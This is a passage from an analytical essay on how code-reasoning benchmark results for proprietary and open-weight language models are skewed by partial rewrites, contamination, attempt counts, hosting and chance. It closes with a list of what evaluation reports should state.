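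In the earlier version, unrolling didn't lower SemCoder's LiveCodeBench score, and Orvalho and Kwiatkowska described the six models as relatively stable under single rewrites. In the latest version, SemCoder lost two thirds of its score. The simplest explanation is that the earlier percentages are shares of the rewritten programs, while the latest are shares of the whole benchmark.

On that reading, we can estimate how many programs had a loop that could be unrolled. SemCoder got 73 unrolled programs right, so if that was 48% of them, there were about 152. There were at least 142, because Gemini 3 got that many right. GPT-5.2's 139 correct answers would then be 91% to 98% of the unrolled programs, and Gemini 3's 142 would be 93% to 100%. GPT-5.2 would have lost at most about 6 points, instead of falling from 97% to 29%.

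The two benchmarks differ as this explanation predicts. CRUXEval's functions are shorter, so fewer of them should contain a `for` loop. After the conversion to `while` loops, GPT-5.2 kept 75% of its score on LiveCodeBench and 49% on CRUXEval. CodeGemma kept 79% and 51%.

The fractions don't match perfectly. Llama 3.2 and GraniteCode kept only 24% of their scores under unrolling, below the minimum of 30% that Gemini 3's result sets for *c*. These two models may have had trouble with unrolled loops, or programs with loops may have been harder for them from the start. *A Tool for In-depth Analysis of Code Execution Reasoning* (2025) reports that models, especially smaller open-weight ones, handle conditional statements better than loops. Deciding between these explanations would require each model's original accuracy on only the programs that the researchers managed to unroll, and their paper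 doesn't give it.

### Why renaming raised scores

Almost every program has a variable to rename, so the missing programs matter much less here. The models other than Gemini 3 did slightly better on renamed LiveCodeBench programs than on the originals, which is odd because renaming can only make code harder to read.

The likely reason is that models had an extra chance, since they got credit for a program if they answered either of its two renamed versions correctly. SemCoder, for example, got 49% of the renamed versions right in the earlier scoring and 62.4% of the programs right in the latest. If its answers to the two versions had always agreed, the second score would also be 49%, and if they had been independent, it would be about 74%. The actual score is about halfway between, as one would expect from a model that often, but not always, gives the same answer to both versions.

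GPT-5.2 had little room to gain, and its score rose from 97.1% to 98.5% on LiveCodeBench and from 86.0% to 87.0% on CRUXEval. In Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's results, it loses heavily only under rewrites that can't be applied to many programs. These results are therefore weaker evidence than they first seemed that GPT-5.2 does much worse on altered code, as it did in Spiess and colleagues' study, where it scored 99% on CRUXEval and renaming lowered its score by 23 points. They also give little independent support to the idea that GPT-5.2 depends on having memorised the original items.

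The study's opening example of a renaming failure is also shaky. The function starts with the set `{1}`, adds numbers until the set has `n` members, and returns their sum. For `n = 1` the loop never runs and the answer is 1. Qwen2.5-Coder first answered 3, as if the loop had run once, then got it right after feedback. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska write that after they renamed the set to `eAJMfVcq`, Qwen2.5-Coder and SemCoder both failed, even with five rounds of feedback. But they also say that SemCoder is one of the two models that can't take feedback. In the talk, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 are the models that fail on the same renamed function.

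### Gemini 3 remains unexplained

Gemini 3 answered all 479 original LiveCodeBench programs correctly but only 326 after renaming, a fall from 100% to 68.1%. GPT-5.2 answered 472 renamed programs correctly, so at least that many existed, and Gemini 3 failed on at least 146 of them. Programs missing from the renamed set therefore can't explain the drop.

The same comparison gives a minimum number of real failures for the other rewrites. Gemini 3 missed at least 82 programs with converted loops, 33 with swapped branches and 24 with mirrored comparisons. It did better than GPT-5.2 only on unrolled loops, by three programs.

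Strange names may confuse Gemini 3. The renamed variables in this study are random strings, and Le and colleagues found that hard-to-read names reduced performance more than misleading ones. When Spiess and colleagues used natural-looking names, Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.4% on the renamed functions.

However, Gemini 3 also did badly here on unaltered code. It scored 76.8% on the original CRUXEval functions, compared with 99.1% for Gemini 3 Pro in Spiess and colleagues' study. For two thirds of the functions it missed, it answered at least one rewritten version correctly. A model that can't work out a function would not usually succeed on a stranger version of it, so the pattern fits occasional lost answers better, for example from failed requests, replies in the wrong format or a time limit.

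A time limit could plausibly explain Gemini 3 Pro's drop, because the model reasons at high effort by default and a long reply could run out of time. Orvalho gives the limit as 90 seconds and the latest version of the paper gives it as five minutes, so it isn't clear which applied to these runs. A time limit also wouldn't obviously explain why the model answered every original LiveCodeBench program in time but not the renamed ones. Counting the timeouts and malformed replies for each rewrite would show whether Gemini 3 got the task wrong or failed to return a valid reply in time.

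### A second measure that favours strong models

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's other measure of stability is the share of programs that a model gets right only after a rewrite. They reason that if the model understood the program, a rewrite that doesn't change the program's meaning shouldn't turn a wrong answer into a right one.

On LiveCodeBench, with all five rewrites combined, this share was 36.5% for SemCoder, 29.4% for Qwen2.5-Coder, 26.9% for Llama 3.2, 2.7% for GPT-5.2 and 0% for Gemini 3. The proprietary models were the most fragile on the first measure but are the most stable on this one.

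This ranking is no more reliable. GPT-5.2 failed only 2.9% of the original programs, so it couldn't have gained more than that, and Gemini 3 couldn't have gained anything. The measure also excludes changes from right to wrong, so Gemini 3 gets a perfect result even though it failed at least 146 renamed programs it had solved under their original names.

Extra attempts also raise scores on this measure. A model had one chance at the original program and at least one more for each rewrite that applied, with up to five tries each time for models that can take feedback. Even a steady model that guesses between a few plausible answers would get some right this way. Part of SemCoder's rise from 48.0% to 84.5% comes from variation in its answers, but the size of the rise depends on how many versions of each program the researchers made.

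### Floors and ceilings

A model can't score below 0% or above 100%, which affects any comparison of drops between a strong model and a weak one. Suppose model A gets 96 of 100 original items right and model B gets 32. The table shows three ways that rewriting the items could affect both models equally.

| What the rewrite does to both models | A | B | Absolute change, A and B | Relative change, A and B |
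|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each loses a quarter of its right answers | 96 → 72 | 32 → 24 | −24 and −8 points | −25% and −25% |
| Each loses 16 points | 96 → 80 | 32 → 16 | −16 and −16 points | −17% and −50% |
| A quarter of each model's answers flip, from right to wrong or from wrong to right | 96 → 73 | 32 → 41 | −23 and +9 points | −24% and +28% |

In the first case, A seems three times as fragile as B when the drop is measured in points, because B has only 32 points to lose. In the second, B seems three times as fragile as A when measured by the relative drop.

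The third case is the most misleading. Both models change the same number of answers, but almost all of A's answers start out right, so its losses show up in its score. B starts with 68 wrong answers, and the ones that turn right offset its losses. Wrong answers turn right this often only when there are few possible outputs, such as `True` and `False`. With open-ended outputs the effect is weaker but in the same direction.

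Relative drops solve only the first problem. They would have shown that GPT-5.2 and CodeGemma lost similar shares of their scores under unrolling, but the loss would still have been about 70% for both, because the programs without a suitable loop lower both scores. It is sounder to keep only the programs that the rewrite changed and count, for each model, how many answers went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. Both counts are informative for a weak model, but mainly the first is for a very accurate one.

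In CodeCrash, Lam and colleagues altered every program and reported relative drops. GPT-4o, an accurate model, had one of the smallest drops when it could write out its reasoning.

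## What makes a comparison between model families fair?

A comparison shows the effect of model family only if the models are alike in everything else, which is rare in code-reasoning studies. The proprietary models are usually larger and newer, their training data may have included the test items, and studies differ in how many times a model may answer and how long its answers may be. These differences can affect scores more than the gaps the studies report. On the original CRUXEval functions, the scores from two studies differ by 13 points for GPT-5.2 and by 22 points for Gemini 3.

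### Size

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 with open-weight models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, and Spiess and colleagues used open-weight models of 1.5 to 14 billion. OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their models, but the research group Epoch AI estimates how much computation their training took. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about 16 times its estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-V3.2 is many times larger than any open-weight model in those two studies.

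For each of five studies, the table compares a strong open-weight model with a strong proprietary one. All scores are for output prediction on unaltered programs.

| Study | Open-weight model | Proprietary model | Gap (points, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiess and colleagues, CRUXEval | Nemotron 14B, 67.3% | Gemini 3 Pro, 99.1% | 32 |
| Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, CRUXEval | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, 59.6% | GPT-5.2, 86.0% | 26 |
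| CoRE | DeepSeek-V3.2, 90.4% | GPT-5, 96.8% | 6 |
| CodeCrash, chain of thought | DeepSeek-V3, 89.5% | GPT-4o, 91.8% | 2 |
| October 2026 benchmark, short runs | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 91.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 93.0% | 2 |

The gap between frontier and open-weight models is wide when the open-weight models are small and narrow when they are very large. The tests and prompts also differ, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from size. Small models can also do well after reasoning training. For example, QwQ-32B came within a point of o3-mini on the randomly generated programs that Yang and colleagues used.

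Comparing models within one family removes some of these differences. On CRUXEval output prediction with direct prompting, Gu and colleagues measured 36.4% for Code Llama with 7 billion parameters, 38.4% with 13 billion and 41.1% with 34 billion, a gain of less than 5 points for about five times the parameters. With chain of thought, *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) reports 50.6% for the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek Coder, 75.1% for its 236-billion-parameter successor and 77.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A researcher would report a gap to Gemini of 27 points using the smaller DeepSeek model but 2 using the larger. The larger model was also newer and trained differently, so size doesn't explain the whole difference between them.

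One remedy is to pair models of similar general ability. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and its proprietary GPT-5 nano scores 141.0. DeepSeek-V3.2, at 146.5, is closer to GPT-5 mini (145.6) than to GPT-5 (150.0). If models matched in this way still differed on code reasoning, we would learn something about the families' particular strengths. To find out what a user gives up by choosing an open-weight model, we would instead need to compare the best model of each kind that the user can run.

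### Release date and the lag in months

The models in one study can be more than two years apart in age. In Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's reference list, the report on Mistral 7B dates from October 2023 and GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Qwen2.5-Coder, the best open-weight model in their results, is 15 months older than GPT-5.2. A model can beat a much larger one that is a year or two older. On CRUXEval, *Seed-Coder* and Qwen2.5-Coder models with 7 or 8 billion parameters beat the older DeepSeek Coder 33B.

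The best open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by much less than that. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is a dated list of estimates of this gap, and Barry added one in October 2026 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Mozilla calculated its estimate from data by METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, and Raschka used a general capability index.

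| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
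| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 6 months (Amazon Ergo) |

None of these estimates covers code reasoning, and a lag in one ability may not hold for another. GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat it by 8.5 points overall on the October 2026 benchmark of program runs.

The lag that Raschka calculates grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, Kimi was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although its score hadn't changed. An estimate of the lag therefore means little without a date. The calculation also leaves out unreleased models, which may have reached the same score earlier.

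A lag can be short in months while the gap in points is large. On a different general index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put the open-weight GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind, because GPT-5.4 had reached the same score, 51, that much earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, but the lag measures only the time since proprietary models passed a given score, not their progress after that.

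Suppose the best proprietary score is 60 from 1 January until a new model scores 90 on 1 April. On 31 March, an open-weight model that scores 60 is three months behind but has no gap in points. A day later it is still about three months behind, but the gap is 30 points.

Real scores also rise unevenly. On 3 December Kimi was 31 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, and Ergo was 45 points behind. Kimi's lag in days was about half of Ergo's, but its gap in points was more than two thirds of Ergo's. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 and an average gap of 8 index points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

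If the length of task that proprietary models can complete doubles every *d* months, a lag of *L* months for open-weight models means that proprietary models can complete tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long. Mozilla reports a lag of 4.4 months, a doubling time of 5.5 months for proprietary models, and a ratio of 1.74, which matches 2^(4.4/5.5). With a doubling time of 3.9 months, the same lag would mean a ratio of 2.2.

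On an easy test, by contrast, the gap in points can be tiny even when one model is half a year behind.

### Contamination

A model trained after a benchmark's publication may have learned its questions and answers. CRUXEval has been online since January 2024 and LiveCodeBench since March 2024. LiveCodeBench's programs are contest submissions that were public before then. Newer models are more likely to have been trained on both benchmarks, so contamination tends to favour the family with the newer model.

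Orvalho and Kwiatkowska suspect that exposure to LiveCodeBench raised the scores of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Qwen3-Coder. They infer this from release dates and didn't test for it. They also write that the other open-weight models they tested came out before the benchmark. But their reference list dates the reports on Granite Code, CodeGemma and Qwen2.5-Coder to May, June and September 2024, after the LiveCodeBench paper, so those models could have been trained on it too. Exposure also doesn't guarantee a near-perfect score. CRUXEval was just as available for training GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which scored 86.0% and 76.8% on it in the same study.

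The evidence that models memorized test programs is stronger for LiveCodeBench than for CRUXEval. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick sometimes gave a program's old output after Le and colleagues had changed its input, and models without reasoning training did better on contest programs from before their training cutoffs than on later ones. Both proprietary and open-weight models showed these signs. For CRUXEval, the main hint is GPT-5.2's near-perfect score on the original inputs, which has other possible explanations.

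Outsiders can rarely tell from a model's downloadable weights whether it was trained on a test. But Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), who built StarCoder2, published identifiers for the source files in its training data. Most of that code came from a September 2023 archive snapshot, four months before CRUXEval appeared, so outsiders can be fairly confident that StarCoder2 didn't learn CRUXEval from those files.

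A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, offers indirect evidence. Open-weight models were about 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see. The gap would be larger on private benchmarks if developers of open-weight models trained on public questions, or close imitations of them, more than their proprietary rivals did. But the private benchmarks may instead test abilities in which open-weight models are weaker. The estimates also depend on how the analysis pairs models with similar scores, and a reply in the post's comments concedes that some of the thresholds may be judgement calls.

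Researchers have several remedies, none of them complete.

- **New inputs** make a memorised output wrong, unless the new output happens to be the same. They don't remove a model's familiarity with the program. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, the October 2026 benchmark, uses custom inputs for this reason, but the researchers concede that models may still know the source code or the algorithm.
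- **Small edits that change the output** also catch memorised answers.
- **Recent programs** work until developers train the next generation. The newest contest programs that Yang and colleagues used date from January 2025 at the latest, so they are no longer new to GPT-5.2, whose cutoff is August 2025.
- **Random programs** are cheap to replace and unlikely to be in any training data, but they look unlike code that people write.
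- **Private test sets** stay clean only if the questions stay private. To test a proprietary model, researchers must send the questions to its owner's servers, whereas they can test an open-weight model on their own machines.

### Attempts, prompts and answer checking

The main studies give models quite different amounts of help.

| Study | Replies per question | Prompt and limits | What counts as correct |
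|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 100 for downloadable models, 10 for GPT models, averaged | Answer only, or chain of thought | The completed assertion runs without an error |
| Yang and colleagues | 5, averaged | Step by step; 4,096 tokens for Qwen2.5-Coder, no limit for QwQ | The stated output is right |
| Orvalho and Kwiatkowska | Up to 5, with feedback after each wrong answer | Answer and explanation in at most 1,000 tokens; five minutes for the whole exchange | Any of the attempts is right |
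| Spiess and colleagues | 1 | Answer only, two solved examples, default settings | Any assertion in the reply is right |
| October 2026 benchmark | 1 | High reasoning or none; one hour with reasoning, half an hour without | The value in the reply matches, even if the format is wrong |

Extra attempts help weaker models more. Gu and colleagues scored the same models with one attempt and with the best of five. GPT-4 rose from 63.4% to 68.7% on output prediction, and Code Llama 34B rose from 41.1% to 56.1%. The gap between them shrank from 22 points to under 13. A table that lists one study's single-attempt scores beside another's best-of-five scores could therefore create or hide a gap of 10 points.

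Time limits can instead penalise models that reason for longer. The October 2026 benchmark gave models with reasoning an hour, so a ten-minute reply counts there, but it would not count in a study that allows five minutes for up to five attempts.

Checking rules can also favour one family. In the October benchmark, 1,231 of the 11,151 replies broke the required format, but 276 of those still contained the right answer. GPT-5.6 Sol produced only 73 malformed replies across its two settings, so at least 203 of the 276 correct answers came from open-weight models. Rejecting every malformed reply would have lowered the open-weight models' combined score by at least 2.5 points. It would have lowered GPT's score by at most 2.3 points, and probably by much less.

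The rule in Spiess and colleagues' study is lenient in another way. Some models kept adding explanations or examples after they had answered, so the researchers accepted a reply if any assertion about the right function call was correct. This avoids penalising a model for the extra text. But a model that gives two different outputs for the same call also gets credit if one is right, which could slightly favour models that don't stop after one answer.

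### One benchmark, two sets of scores

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska and Spiess and colleagues both ran GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 on the 800 original CRUXEval functions.

| Model | Spiess and colleagues | Orvalho and Kwiatkowska | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 86.0% | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 99.2% | 76.8% | 22.4 |

The two studies probably used the same models, though neither gives exact version names. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska list 18 November 2025 as the release date of their Gemini 3. Epoch AI gives the same date for Gemini 3 Pro, which Spiess and colleagues tested, and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash came out a month later. Both studies say GPT-5.2 was released in December 2025.

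It is surprising that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's scores are lower, because they let the models explain their answers and retry up to four times after feedback, which should raise scores. For GPT-5.2, the unexpected scores are mainly in Spiess and colleagues' study. In Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's LiveCodeBench tests, 8.6% of GPT-5.2's correct answers came only after feedback. If the share was similar in their CRUXEval tests, its first attempts there were right about 79% of the time. That matches the 76% to 80% it scored in Spiess and colleagues' study on inputs that run without errors, except on the original functions with the original prompt. In the one exchange that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska published, GPT-5.2 also answered before explaining, so being allowed to explain may not have helped its first attempt.

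This doesn't work for Gemini 3, which scored at least 95% on ordinary inputs in all of Spiess and colleagues' conditions. Its 76.8% score is more likely to reflect lost or late replies, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm that.

Downloadable models also get different scores in different studies. Mistral 7B scored 31.7% on CRUXEval output prediction in Gu and colleagues' results and 23.8% in Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's, where it had one attempt. The studies may have used different versions of the model. The gap is smaller when the protocols are more alike. With chain of thought, Code Llama 34B scored 46.0% in Gu and colleagues' results and 43.9% in *Seed-Coder*. Two points is a reasonable guess at how much careful repetitions differ, while a gap of 13 or 22 points indicates that the researchers ran different things.

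For this reason, comparing a proprietary model's score from one paper with an open-weight model's score from another doesn't measure the gap between families. GPT-5.2's 99.2% in one study and Qwen2.5-Coder's 59.6% in another are about 40 points apart, but the second study tested both models and reports a gap of 26 points.

### Who serves the model

An endpoint is the served version of a model that a researcher queries, including its settings and hosting. Several companies may offer the same open-weight model, and they can store the weights at lower precision to save memory, cap the length of replies, or convert the prompt into the model's input format differently. Any of these could change the score while the model's name stays the same.

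None of the main code-reasoning studies compared hosts, so the size of this effect on output prediction is unknown. It might explain some odd results. In TREAT, for example, false comments in the code greatly lowered the score of Qwen3-235B but not that of the smaller Qwen3-32B.

General indexes don't help, because they can average out differences in hosting and reasoning settings. Epoch AI's data lists DeepSeek-V3.2 once through DeepSeek's own service and once through the hosting company Fireworks, with the same score of 146.46 for both. Claude Opus 4.6 also has the same score, 155.28, whether the entry is for no reasoning or for up to 120,000 tokens of it. This simplification is sensible for a broad ranking, but readers can't tell from it which configuration produced the score.

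Proprietary endpoints can also change over time. Spiess and colleagues warn that their results are tied to particular versions of the GPT and Gemini services, and the October 2026 benchmark paper warns that endpoints may drift, but neither measured the drift. The name `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` identifies a dated version, while `gemini-3-pro-preview` does not. Some services may also use more than one model. Mozilla notes that the index it cites scored Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol as deployed systems with fallbacks.

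A researcher who records the weights file, precision and software can rerun the same open-weight model years later, whereas a proprietary model may have changed or disappeared. To measure how hosting affects scores, researchers could send the same questions on the same day to several hosts and to one local copy at full precision. To measure drift over time, they could send a fixed set of questions to one endpoint every month. Both tests would need many questions, because chance alone can move a score by several points.

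### Chance

On short runs in the October 2026 benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 366 of 400 questions right (91.5%) and GLM-5.3 got 349 (87.2%). With *n* questions and accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

which here is about 2.2 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the difference of 4.3 points has an interval from roughly 0 to 8.5. DeepSeek could be much better at these tasks, or hardly better at all.

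That calculation ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. McNemar's test uses this by looking only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. If DeepSeek alone was right on *b* questions and GLM alone on *c*, the test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

and a value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the models were equally good. The totals fix *b* − *c* at 17 but not *b* + *c*. The table shows three possibilities.

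| How the two models' errors overlap | DeepSeek alone right | GLM alone right | Statistic | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as independent errors would | 47 | 30 | 3.8 | About 5% |
| More often | 29 | 12 | 7.0 | Under 1% |
| DeepSeek fails only where GLM fails | 17 | 0 | 17.0 | Under 0.01% |

The same programs are usually hard for different models, so the true figures are probably closer to the middle row than to the top one. Outsiders can't calculate them because the paper doesn't include the individual answers. Publishing one line per question and model would make this possible.

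Spiess and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare each model's answers on original and altered code. Llama 3.1 8B lost about 3.3 points both when they renamed variables and when they rewrote the code, but only the first drop was statistically significant. This is probably because rewriting changed more answers in both directions, which makes the same net loss more likely to occur by chance. They ran 28 tests, and at the 5% level one or two would look significant even if no alteration had any effect. Twelve were significant, so most of those effects are real, but the weakest deserve caution.

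Answers about the same program are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a function may get several questions about it wrong. In the October 2026 benchmark, models with high reasoning scored 22.8 points lower on the long inputs to the Python programs than on the short ones. Treating the 1,372 pairs of answers as independent would give a 95% interval of about 20.4 to 25.3. The benchmark's interval, computed by randomly sampling whole programs and keeping all the answers about each one together, is 18.0 to 27.9. This is twice as wide, and about as wide as 340 independent pairs would give, which is close to the 314 programs that the pairs came from.

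The same caution applies to Spiess and colleagues' finding that accuracy falls as a run involves more decisions. Their test on the pooled results treats about 115,000 answers as independent observations, though they come from 14 models and at most 800 functions. The trend may well be real, but the tiny p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Repeated runs also measure how much a model's score varies on the same questions. Suppose a model has an even chance of getting each of 100 questions right and always gives the same result on the other 300. Its total would typically vary by about 5 questions, or 1.25 points, and the difference between two such models by about 1.8 points. Repeating the test could therefore have reversed GPT-5.6 Sol's 1.5-point lead over DeepSeek on short runs.

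A model's score depends on how missing answers are counted. Of the 11,200 replies planned in the October study, 49 never arrived, and 47 of those were from GPT-5.6 Sol with minimal reasoning. Its score is 25.2% if the missing replies are excluded and 24.5% if they count as wrong. The difference is small here, but it grows with the number of missing replies. These are seldom random, because hard questions tend to produce long reasoning, which is more likely to hit a time limit. Excluding those questions would raise the score of a model that often fails to finish, while counting them as wrong would make its score depend on its host's speed as well as its reasoning ability.

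### What a report should state

- The exact model version, its release date and, where known, its size and training cutoff
- The host, the numerical precision of the weights and the dates of the queries
- The full prompt, the reasoning setting, and the limits on tokens and time
- The number of attempts per question, and whether the model received feedback
- How the researchers extracted answers, and the score with missing and malformed replies counted both ways
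- How many programs each change applied to, and how many answers went from right to wrong and from wrong to right
- Intervals that treat questions about one program as a group, and the variation between repeated runs
- Every reply, so that others can regrade them
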